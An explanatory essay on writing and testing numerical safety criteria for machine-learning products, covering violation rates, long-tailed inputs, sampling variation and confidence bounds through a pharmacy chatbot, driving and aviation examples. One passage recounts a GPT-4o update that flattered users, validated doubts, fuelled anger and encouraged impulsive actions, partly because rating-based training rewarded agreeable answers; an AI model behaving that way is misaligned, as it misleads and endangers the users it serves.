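# Setting and Testing Safety Criteria for Machine-Learning Products with Rare Inputs

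## Safety criteria, input distributions and long tails

A safety criterion for a machine-learning product states what the product must not do and how often a breach is acceptable, in terms that can be checked against test data. A machine-learning product, such as a chatbot, a driver-assistance system or a program that reads X-rays, is software whose behaviour comes largely from a model fitted to examples rather than from rules written by programmers. Developers can often compare the behaviour of ordinary software with a specification. A fitted model usually has no adequate specification, so its makers tend to rely on spot checks, in which they try the model on a few inputs, usually chosen by hand. Spot checks catch frequent failures but provide very little information about a failure that happens once in fifty thousand uses, which will still occur in a product used millions of times.

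Aviation offers a precedent for numerical safety criteria. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes the "quantitative safety objectives" that engineers set for civil aircraft, each an upper limit on the average probability of an adverse event. The limit is one in a thousand per flight hour for a failure that slightly reduces safety margins or causes passengers discomfort, and it is lower for failures with worse effects. Engineers have applied such limits to hardware, but the prevailing guidelines for software require a rigorous development process instead of failure probabilities. Pai expects that components with learned behaviour will have to satisfy both kinds of requirement.

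### A pharmacy assistant

In this invented example, a pharmacy chain's website has a chat assistant that receives one million dosing questions a month. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. All figures for this example are also invented.

The assistant must not state a dose above the labelled maximum. This is its *critical condition*, a requirement on the product's behaviour whose breach could cause serious harm, stated so that each case can be marked as met or violated. "Give safe advice" would not qualify, because two reviewers could disagree about whether the same answer met it. A violation does not always lead to injury, since the customer may check the box or take less than the assistant suggested. The textbook chapter *Safety* treats safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings. On that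 view, the condition covers one step in a sequence of events that ends with a person swallowing tablets, and it is the step that the product's makers can observe directly.

The *violation rate* is the share of cases in real use that violate the critical condition. Twenty excessive doses in a month of one million questions would be a rate of 2 in 100,000. The *tolerance* is the highest violation rate the team will accept for release, chosen before testing by weighing the harm a violation could cause. At this volume, a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 would allow about ten violations a month, and a tolerance of 1 in a million would allow about one.

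Both numbers need a *unit of exposure*, the unit the rate is counted per, such as a request, a conversation, a user, an hour or a mile. If an average conversation contains five dosing questions, 1 violation in 100,000 questions is roughly 5 in 100,000 conversations. A team that sets its tolerance per conversation but measures per question will understate its violation rate by a factor of five. Pai makes this kind of adjustment for a system that warns pilots of No Entry signs near runways. The limit for missed signs starts at 4 in 10,000 per flight, and Pai halves it, assuming that an aircraft meets two such signs on an average four-hour flight.

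The violation rate depends on the questions as much as on the model. The *input distribution* is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Write *p* for the share of traffic that one kind of question makes up, and *v* for the chance that an answer to that kind violates the condition. Then

violation rate = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + …

with one term for every kind. Suppose that 90% of questions concern adults and go wrong once in a million times, while 10% concern children and go wrong once in a thousand. The overall rate is about 1 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the children's doses. If the chain then advertises the assistant to parents and their share rises to 20%, the violation rate doubles although nobody has touched the model.

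For this reason a test needs a *representative sample*, meaning test inputs drawn so that each kind appears about as often as in real use, or with known weights that restore those frequencies. A team may test children's questions at ten times their real frequency if it gives each of those results a tenth of the weight. Medicine has many examples of unrepresentative samples. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines, and that systems for diagnosing pneumonia or retinal disease perform poorly on data from different hospitals.

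### The long tail

The *long tail* is the many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of use. If 1,000 kinds of dosing question each account for 1 in 100,000 of the assistant's traffic, together they make up 1% of traffic, or 10,000 questions a month, although any one kind turns up only about ten times. If the assistant gives an excessive dose in one in ten of these cases, it produces 1,000 violations a month, about one for each kind. Someone reading the complaints would see a thousand apparently unrelated errors and would be tempted to dismiss each as a fluke.

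How much safer a product becomes when engineers fix the failures they find also depends on how those failures are distributed among rare inputs. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk on self-driving vehicles, compares two imaginary worlds in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing reveals about 1% of them, and fixing all of those only improves the average to one surprise per 1.01 million miles. Koopman labelled the real world's heavy tail with a question mark, which seems fair because the tail in this example is assumed, and only data can show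 how heavy the tail is in a given field.

Data on long tails are easiest to find for language. Word frequencies approximately follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to a power of its rank. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) fitted this law to several text collections and found that it explained over 99% of the variation in most of them, with a power close to 1 for the core vocabulary. At a power of exactly 1, the hundredth most common word appears a hundredth as often as the most common one. Some topics are also much rarer than others. In the chatbot conversations of *ThoughtTrace* (2026), health and medicine made up 5.5%, news 0.2% and fiction 0.1%.

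Questions combine such elements, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the traffic. With 500 medicines, six age groups, five forms such as tablet or syrup, and twenty other conditions a patient might have, the pharmacy assistant faces 300,000 combinations. A million questions a month would average about three per combination, but a few combinations take most of the traffic, so many will get none.

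Driving data shows a similar pattern. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at the robotaxi company Waymo for difficult, unusual scenes, such as those with animals or furniture on the road or special vehicles. An automated filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of that, which left 0.03% of the total. This figure depends on the filter, which misses scenes outside its criteria, and on the definition of "rare". *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which presents another dataset of driving scenes, ranks types of scene by frequency and uses a cumulative threshold of 80% to find the tail. It counts night driving as long-tail because 88% of its scenes are in daylight. Night driving is therefore 400 times as frequent in that dataset as the entire tail is in the Waymo logs, so a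 safety criterion is more useful if it gives frequencies instead of using the word "rare".

In medical imaging, the long tail comes from the diseases themselves. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) notes that a few findings account for most abnormal chest X-rays while the vast majority of findings are relatively rare, and that the same is true of many other diagnostic exams. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account of the same competition, sorts findings into bands that range from above 10% of cases to below 0.1%.

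### Three sources of rarity

A violation can be rare because the input is rare. Suppose a customer asks about a medicine that hardly anyone takes. The model has seen little text about it, and its answer is nearly always wrong. In the formula, *p* is tiny and *v* is large. However, the inputs that are rare in use may differ from those that are rare in the training data. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case for vehicles as anything under-represented in training. This includes common things that the training set lacked, such as high-visibility vests when the data came from drives that avoided construction zones.

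A violation can also be a rare output to a common input. Language models usually sample their answers, drawing each word at random, with likelier words drawn more often. The same question can then receive a correct answer thousands of times and a dangerous one once. Here *p* is large and *v* is tiny. If 200,000 customers a month ask about the same painkiller and the assistant overstates the dose once in 50,000 answers, four customers a month get the wrong figure. Pai's image classifier cannot fail this way because it does not change in use and always gives the same response to a given image.

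*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a test that uses one answer per request misses harmful answers. The study gave 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the safeguards, to five openly available models that had undergone safety training. It compared a single answer to each request, built from the most likely word at every step, with 10,000 sampled answers. With the larger sample, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

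These models are small compared with current commercial ones, and the requests were harmful by design, so the percentages do not apply to a pharmacy. The *judge*, the person, rule or model that decides whether an output violates the condition, was also a model, and its errors could inflate the percentages. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 at random would mark about 63% of requests as having a harmful answer even if none did. The direction of the result is still plausible, but the size of the jump depends on the judge's precision.

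If a model always chose the most likely next word, it would give the same answer each time it received the same wording. But customers word the same question in countless ways, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewrites of a request could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Harmful answers would then be rare because customers rarely use the wordings that produce them.

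The remaining source is a rare combination of ordinary circumstances. Koopman's example is a stop sign, a pole and a pedestrian. If someone is leaning on a fixed pole, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a woman, was somewhat similar. According to the National Academies, the vehicle's software failed to identify a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road at night. It switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", and braking came late.

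For the pharmacy assistant, suppose that 5% of questions concern a certain syrup, 2% concern a toddler and 1% concern a double-strength bottle. If these were unrelated, all three would coincide in 1 question in 100,000. This combination is itself a rare input, but a tester who checks the syrup, the toddler and the strong bottle separately will miss a failure that occurs only when all three coincide. The estimate of 1 in 100,000 is also unreliable, because circumstances tend to occur together. If parents of toddlers buy the syrup more often than other customers do, the true figure is higher.

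### Accuracy and the violation rate

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, so it counts every error equally. The violation rate counts only breaches of the critical condition, and it can rise even when accuracy improves. For example, one version of the assistant might be 98% accurate and make 20,000 errors a month, nearly all of them needless referrals to a pharmacist and five of them excessive doses. A new version might be 99% accurate and make 10,000 errors a month, of which 200 are excessive doses. A team that tracked only accuracy would release the new version, even though its violation rate is forty times that of the old one.

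The long tail makes this worse, because an assistant that failed on every one of the 1,000 rare kinds of question would lose only one percentage point of accuracy. *Safety* likewise observes that corner cases in general rarely show up in test sets and affect overall accuracy only slightly.

Other averages can be misleading in a similar way. The winning program for known findings in the X-ray competition scored an average of 0.926 out of 1 across 30 categories on a common measure, the chance that a program ranks an image with a finding above one without it. At the fixed threshold for flagging a finding, the same program caught on average only 30% of the findings present. Dong and colleagues warn that the ranking measure can mislead when most images lack the finding, because the many easy negatives dominate it.

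### True rates, estimates and confidence

The formula describes the true violation rate over all the use that the product would get under a fixed input distribution. Pai defines a model's failure probability as a limit over an infinite sequence of inputs. Nobody can run an infinite sequence, so a test can only estimate the rate. If three of 10,000 representative questions produce an excessive dose, the estimate is 3 in 10,000, but another 10,000 questions might well have produced one or six.

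Performance estimates are least reliable for rare kinds of input. In the X-ray competition, five of six teams scored lower on very rare findings than on common ones, as one would expect, but the winner scored higher. For one finding, hydropneumothorax (fluid and air around the lung), the winner scored a perfect 1.000 and no other team exceeded 0.167. The test set held 1,400 images, and very few may have shown the condition. If only one did, a program that happened to rank it first would score 1.000.

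How much a test can show depends on whether its cases are *independent*, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances for another. A thousand rewordings of one question about one syrup are not independent, because most will fail if the model has the wrong maximum for that syrup and most will pass if it has the right one. Even when cases are independent and the failure rate is known, the number of failures varies. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That averages one harmful output a day, but about 37% of days would have none.

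An upper confidence bound allows for such luck by giving a high estimate of the true violation rate, computed from the test results. If the pharmacy team could repeat its whole test many times with new questions, a 95% bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. This percentage, called the *confidence*, describes how reliable the method is over repeated tests, not the chance that this particular assistant is safe. Even a test with no violations has a bound above zero.

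The bound accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. If the team took its questions only from adults, the bound may be tight but far below the true rate, and more questions from adults will tighten it without correcting this error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which studies forecasts of a model's worst behaviour from a limited set of tests, notes that these forecasts tend to be too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in use.

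## Why a few checks say little about rare failures

Suppose the pharmacy team tries its assistant on 20 questions and finds nothing wrong. The value of that result depends on how often a dangerous assistant would pass the same check. If a random question leads to a violation with probability *p*, it passes with probability 1 − *p*. Two independent questions both pass with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *n* independent questions all pass with probability

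(1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a violation rate of 0.1%, the chance of 20 clean answers is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. An assistant with that rate would give 1,000 excessive doses a month, yet 49 out of 50 teams that tried 20 questions would see none. An assistant with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass the same check 99.98% of the time, so the check hardly distinguishes between two assistants whose violation rates differ by a factor of 100.

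Twenty checks are better at exposing frequent failures than rare ones. An assistant that fails on 20% of questions would pass all twenty only about 1% of the time, and one that fails on 14% would pass about 5% of the time. A clean result is therefore decent evidence that the failure rate is below 14%, but a rate just under that would still mean about 140,000 violations a month at this volume. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes hundreds of thousands of cases.

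The exponent *n* counts only independent checks, so 20 rewordings of one question may tell the team little more than a single check would.

### Repairing failures one at a time

Each of the 1,000 rare kinds of dosing question makes up 1 in 100,000 of the assistant's traffic. Suppose the assistant always gives an excessive dose for 500 of these kinds and never for any other question. Its violation rate is 500 in 100,000, or 0.5%, which means 5,000 excessive doses a month. A random sample of 20 questions would still contain none of these failures about 90% of the time, because 0.995²⁰ is about 0.90.

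If the team finds and repairs five of the failing kinds, 495 remain and the failure rate falls only to 0.495%. Finding those five takes about 1,000 random questions, since only one question in 200 fails. By the same formula, the probability that *n* random questions all miss a given failing kind is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. If the team continues, the expected results are as follows.

| Random questions tested | Failing kinds found | Violation rate after repairs | Violations a month |
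|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4999% | 4,999 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.495% | 4,950 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 0.184% | 1,839 |
| 300,000 | 475 | 0.025% | 249 |
| 620,000 | 499 | 0.001% | 10 |

The figures in the table depend on the team recognising every violation and on every repair working without breaking anything else. Under those conditions, patching brings the violation rate down to 1 in 100,000 after 620,000 checked answers, or less than a month of traffic. But if the same initial rate of 0.5% came from 50,000 failing kinds of question, each making up 1 in 10 million questions, the team would have to check about 62 million answers to reach that level, or more than five years of traffic. Both versions start with the same violation rate, and the team could not tell them apart with 20 checks.

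### Estimating what a sample has missed

The team cannot directly count the kinds of question it has never seen, but it can estimate their share of traffic using Good–Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, repeats Good's account that Turing developed the method while breaking the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

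The *missing mass* is the probability that the next input belongs to a kind absent from the sample. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives the Good–Turing estimate of this probability as the number of kinds that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. Suppose the team draws 10,000 questions at random from its logs and sorts them by medicine, age group and form. If 600 kinds appear exactly once, the estimated missing mass is 600/10,000, or 6%. Of a million questions a month, about 60,000 would then be of kinds absent from the sample.

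The team can use kinds in the sample to learn about kinds outside it because a kind with share *p* appears exactly once in *n* draws with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the average missing mass of a sample with one draw fewer. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that the excess is always less than 1/*n*, which is 0.01 percentage points here.

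Chance matters more than this bias. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003: with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*n*)

of the true missing mass. For 10,000 questions and 95% confidence, this comes to about 5 percentage points, so the team could conclude only that the missing mass is between roughly 1% and 11%. A million questions would narrow the margin to half a percentage point, which is still 500 times a tolerance of 1 in 100,000. The guarantee is loose partly because it holds for every possible distribution of questions. The 2014 paper also cites a proof that no method can reliably get the missing mass right in proportion to its size without assumptions about the distribution. Good–Turing can therefore warn a team that its sample has missed a lot, but it is a poor way to show that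 the sample has missed almost nothing.

The estimate also depends on how the team defines a kind. Sorting the same questions by medicine alone would produce fewer kinds and a smaller missing mass than sorting them by medicine, age group and form. The finer sorting is more useful if the assistant's errors depend on age or form.

A model may answer correctly about a medicine that no tester tried, so the missing mass is an upper limit on how much unseen kinds can add to the violation rate. *STADS* applies similar reasoning to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software. When a fuzzer has exposed no error, the paper uses the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on the probability that an error remains undiscovered. That reasoning works less well for a chat assistant, which can fail on a kind of question that it previously answered correctly. *Blind-Spot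 Mass* (2026) adapts the method to machine learning and addresses a related weakness by estimating the share of use that falls in kinds with too few examples, including those with none.

The same calculation can estimate the violation rate that will remain after the team repairs every failure it found. The team counts only the *failing* kinds that appeared exactly once and divides by the number of questions. In the example with 500 failing kinds, an average of 184 would appear exactly once in a test of 100,000 questions, so the estimate would be 0.184%, which matches the table.

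### The heavy tail in automated driving

Koopman imagines two worlds in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so a billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises in either world. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, nearly all of them occur several times and almost none occurs exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the rate remaining after repairs is close to zero. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 occur exactly once, and the estimate is 0.99 surprises per million miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which is the figure Koopman gives. Engineers who log failures can therefore use repeats to check which of these worlds theirs resembles.

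Koopman argues that real roads may resemble the world with 100,000 kinds. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety through a simple "drive/fail/fix" process. He calculates that if critical mishaps occur once every 100 million miles, developers need about a billion miles of testing, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Closed courses and simulators avoid some of the danger, but he points out that they test only situations that engineers have thought of.

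The table shows that patching failures one at a time can work well when the kinds that fail are few enough for testing to find. Even a huge number of possible failures doesn't prove that patching can never bring the rate near zero, because the rate also depends on how likely each failure is. A system with 100 interacting parts, for example, has about 1.2 billion different groups of six, and if each group could fail in its own way, no team could repair them all. But a billion failures that each occur once in a billion years of use would add up to about one failure a year, which would matter less than a single fault that causes a failure every week.

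The claim that patching is hopeless also assumes that the failures are unrelated as well as numerous, so that each repair removes only one kind. But many failures can share a cause. If the assistant fails on 300 kinds of question because it confuses the strengths of syrups, correcting that error could remove all 300 kinds of failure, including those no tester has seen.

Another objection is that the rate only has to be below the tolerance, not near zero. Koopman accepts this in his more recent essay. He writes that safety never depended on catching every edge case, and asks whether developers can catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks this is at least a decade away for robotaxis, if it is possible at all. Meanwhile, robotaxi companies use remote human assistants for unfamiliar situations, so they do not have to train the vehicles for every surprise. However,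 the vehicle has to detect that it needs help, and Koopman notes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

Developers can also respond quickly after release. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black describe a safety argument in which a company watches closely for unusual situations and responds to near misses before a similar situation causes a loss. They add that this argument must deal with edge cases that occur together. A pharmacy might have time to correct an error about one obscure medicine, but it would have less if a packaging change for a popular painkiller made thousands of answers wrong on the same day.

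However, repairs do not always work. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its vehicles to stop for school buses. He suspects that such failures are harder to correct when one large model learns the whole driving task, but says the cause is still uncertain. Repairs can also create a false impression of progress. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the "pesticide paradox": a system that developers have debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. If the pharmacy team keeps making repairs and rerunning the same 20 questions, it will eventually get 20 correct answers, regardless of how the system handles other questions.

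The evidence supports the claim that a team cannot tell from the number of repairs how much safer its product has become, but not the broader claim that patching must fail. The team can measure the improvement by testing the product on new random questions or by counting the kinds of failure that appear only once.

### Hand-picked inputs

The 10% chance of finding a failure assumes that the 20 questions are drawn at random from real use. Spot checks are usually less likely to find one, because testers choose the inputs themselves. If a tester asks 20 questions about the chain's fifty best-selling medicines, and none of the 500 failing kinds of question concerns those medicines, the chance of finding a failure is zero.

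Choosing questions by hand can also make failures much easier to find. A pharmacist who suspects trouble with unusual medicines might take all 20 questions from the 1,000 rare kinds. Half of those kinds fail, so the chance of missing the problem would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The test would almost certainly reveal that the assistant is dangerous, but its failure rate of about 50% would be a hundred times the rate in real use.

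Weighting the results could correct for this, but testers rarely choose inputs by a rule from which the weights could be calculated. Without weights, the results have no known relation to the violation rate, so neither 20 good answers nor 10 bad ones can be used to estimate it.

### One answer to each question

Spot checks also tend to use one answer per question, which hides random variation between answers to the same question. Two researchers have measured how much this matters for refusals, where a model declines a harmful request.

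In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four openly available models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. The *temperature* controls how random the choice of each word is, and a seed is the number that starts the random choices. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label.

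Larsen also compared single runs of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with the most common label among all 20 runs. A single run matched this majority label 92.5% of the time. The majority label from three runs matched it 95.1% of the time, and the majority label from ten runs matched it 97.8% of the time. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, a single run matched the majority label from the five runs at that temperature 98.7% of the time. At a temperature of 1.0, this fell to 90.3%.

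These figures show that a single answer can misrepresent a model's usual behaviour, but usual behaviour is not enough to judge whether a model meets a critical condition. Suppose a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once. The majority label is "refusal", and a single run matches it 95% of the time, yet the model violates the condition in 5% of its answers. A pharmacy assistant that overstated the dose in 5% of its answers to each question would be unusable, even though a majority vote would classify every question as safe.

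Many of the label changes in Larsen were less serious ones, between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The changes were also concentrated in certain topics. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By this definition, 89% of the requests about copyright were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen suggests that models answer less consistently when it is unclear what counts as harmful. Some of the variation also came from the labelling, because the labelling model occasionally gave different labels to identical answers.

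Checking 20 answers to the same question also reveals only variation that occurs fairly often. If the pharmacy assistant overstates the dose of a painkiller once in 50,000 answers, a set of 20 answers to that question has only a 0.04% chance of including the error. For this reason, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 answers per request.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models 90 prompts from an existing safety benchmark, five in each of 18 risk categories. At a temperature of zero, he compared a shallow test of three answers per prompt with a deep test of 100. In the shallow test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. In the deep test, GPT-OSS failed in 7.8% of its answers and Gemma in 19.5%.

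This comparison depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, while most of Gemma's were answers that neither refused clearly nor gave harmful content. If only harmful answers count, the failure rates are 1.3% for GPT-OSS and 5.4% for Gemma. If unclear refusals also count but gibberish does not, the rates are 1.7% and 19.5%.

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences between models, but the number of answers per prompt probably does not explain the whole gap between the shallow and deep results. The shallow score gave unclear refusals half credit, whereas the deep failure rate counted them as full failures. Giving them half credit in the deep results too yields about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma, still well below the shallow scores. Taking more answers to the same prompts makes an average more precise but does not tend to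 lower it, so some other difference between the two tests may have contributed.

The evidence is stronger for individual prompts. Broadwater's *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), another write-up of the same experiment, reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three answers, and that the estimated failure rate for most prompts settled only after 20 to 50 answers. It lists about 225 prompts instead of 90, so its exact percentages need some caution, but the pattern fits (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A prompt with a 5% failure rate passes three tries 86% of the time.

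Learning how reliable a model is on a particular question requires repeated answers to it, but repetition is less important for estimating the overall violation rate. If the pharmacy team can check 9,000 answers, it will usually get a more precise estimate of that rate from one answer to each of 9,000 random questions than from 100 answers to each of 90. The set of 9,000 questions captures variation in both questions and answers, provided that the assistant runs with the same settings as in real use.

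### What spot checks can find

The strongest reason to keep spot checks is that a measurement covers only the conditions somebody thought to define. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a team relies on measurements alone. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

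OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results with the old one, users seemed to like the new version. The company also ran "vibe checks", in which experienced staff spend time talking to a new model. Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test before the release specifically measured sycophancy.

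OpenAI released the update, favouring the good measurements over the testers' unease. It later called this "the wrong call" and said the testers had noticed a problem that its other checks missed. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, also thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. OpenAI said it would give more weight to spot checks, let concerns block a release even if it could not measure them exactly, and add tests for sycophancy.

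The A/B tests had another weakness, because the fault itself could increase users' approval. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. If so, a test of whether users like a model would give higher scores for the behaviour it was meant to detect. A larger A/B test would not have fixed this, because it would only have measured the same approval more precisely.

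This is a single case, and the company concerned wrote the account. Outsiders also rarely hear about releases in which testers felt uneasy and nothing went wrong, so the episode cannot show how often such unease is justified. It also does not show that spot checks can find rare failures, because the update changed the model's general manner, which a tester could notice within a few conversations. If a fault appears in 30% of conversations and the tester can recognise it, 20 independent checks will miss it less than 0.1% of the time.

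The pharmacy team might benefit if a pharmacist reads 20 answers and finds no excessive dose, but notices that one answer tells a customer to take two tablets after missing one. Each dose is below the labelled maximum, so the test for excessive doses would not flag this advice. The pharmacist cannot tell from one answer how often the assistant gives it, but the team now knows to measure this.

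## Turning a harm into a measurable condition with a tolerance

When a pharmacist notices dangerous advice in the assistant's answers, the team must decide which answers are violations before it can count them, and then decide how many it would accept. Starting from the harm, the team defines a condition, then a unit of exposure, a severity class, a tolerance and a required confidence. Safety engineers follow a similar order. In the National Academies' list of steps, they analyze hazards, assess risks and choose safeguards before writing the safety requirements, and test later.

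### Two criteria for the pharmacy assistant

The harm is that a customer or a customer's child takes too much of a medicine and becomes ill or dies. The condition covers the earlier step that the team can observe, an answer that recommends too much of the medicine.

Reviewers would soon disagree about how to apply the condition "must not state a dose above the labelled maximum". An answer might repeat a customer's excessive figure in order to warn against it, or recommend doses that are each within the limit but add up to too much in a day. The customer might not have mentioned a child's age. A fuller version settles these cases: *the answer must not recommend or permit more than the product's current label allows, in a single dose or in 24 hours, for the person described; if the question gives no age, the lowest limit on the label applies.* Advice to take two tablets after missing one can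 pass this test, so if pharmacists consider that advice dangerous, they need to write a separate condition for it.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives a similar example from driving. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague until engineers specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the system should detect one, and how many misses in a row are tolerable. Burton writes such requirements as guarantees that the output must meet whenever the input satisfies certain assumptions. The assumptions need as much scrutiny as the guarantees, because each one removes cases from the count. If the pharmacy team assumes that parents state the child's age, and half of them do not, the measured rate excludes the violations in that half, even though they still reach children.

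The team also needs a requirement for usefulness, because an assistant that answers every question with "ask a pharmacist" never violates the condition.

The unit of exposure is one dosing question, because a customer could act on a wrong figure in any answer. Violations range from half a tablet too many to a fatal overdose, so the team puts the worst ones in a separate severity class. It defines a potentially lethal dose as one that the chain's toxicologist judges could kill a person of the age described. Such a dose is also above the labelled maximum, so it counts towards both rates. The team then sets two tolerances.

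| | Any dose above the labelled maximum | Potentially lethal dose |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 1 in 1,000 questions | 1 in 1 million questions |
| Expected violations a month at the tolerance | 1,000 | 1 |
| Expected violations a year at the tolerance | 12,000 | 12 |

The team could defend a thousand excessive doses a month only with evidence that most of them would do little harm.

The remaining choice is the confidence. For potentially lethal doses the team might prefer 99% to 95%, which takes about half as many test questions again. The complete criterion would then be: *release the assistant only if the 99% upper confidence bound on the rate of potentially lethal doses is at most 1 in 1 million questions, in a representative sample of what customers ask.*

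### An alert for taxiing aircraft

Pai follows similar steps for the system that warns pilots of No Entry signs near runways. The safety assessment rates a missing alert as minor because the alert only backs up pilots, who also look out for the signs. After engineers divide the limit for minor failures among the parts of the system that could fail, the sign detector may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

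The condition includes a deadline. The system has to work from at most 85 metres away. An aircraft taxiing at the top speed of 30 knots covers about 46 metres during a pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves the detector about 19 metres, or just over a second, to find the sign. It examines 12 images in that time, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six.

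The system therefore misses a sign if the detector misses it in seven or more images. If each image has a 0.1 chance of a miss, and the misses are independent, the probability of this is the sum of

C(12, *i*) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ

for *i* from 7 to 12, where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. There are 792 ways to choose seven, so the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 in 100,000. The other terms bring the total to about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the budget.

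By the same formula, a per-image miss rate of about 0.124 would use up the whole budget, so Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. Confirming a sign after five detections instead of six would allow a miss rate of just over 0.17 but would presumably cause more false alarms, which Pai leaves to later work.

The requirement for single images is fairly easy to test. Pai wants the measured miss rate to be within 0.012 of the true one, which is half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. A general inequality for averages, Hoeffding's, then requires at least

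ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²)

independent images, or 26,393. If the detector misses no more than 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.112, which would still meet the budget.

All of this assumes that the misses are independent. If they are, a system whose detector misses 1 image in 10 will miss about 5 signs in 100,000. If the misses always coincided, so that the detector found a sign either in all 12 images or in none, the system would miss 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the budget. The per-image miss rate would be the same in both cases, so a test on unrelated single images could not tell them apart.

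Misses that coincide can exceed the budget even when they are rare. Suppose that on 1 approach in 1,000, low sun behind the sign hides it in all 12 images. These approaches add only 0.001 to the per-image miss rate, but they cause the system to miss at least 1 sign in 1,000, five times the budget.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, because they come in sequence from one camera, but argues that the calculation only sets the requirements, which engineers must verify with realistic, correlated images. This is reasonable as long as engineers also test how often the system misses a sign over a whole approach. The example of the low sun shows that a detector can meet the per-image requirement and still exceed the budget, contrary to Pai's claim that any detector that meets the requirements will stay within it. For 95% confidence, engineers would need to test about 15,000 whole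 approaches without a missed sign, counting the 12 images from each approach as a single case.

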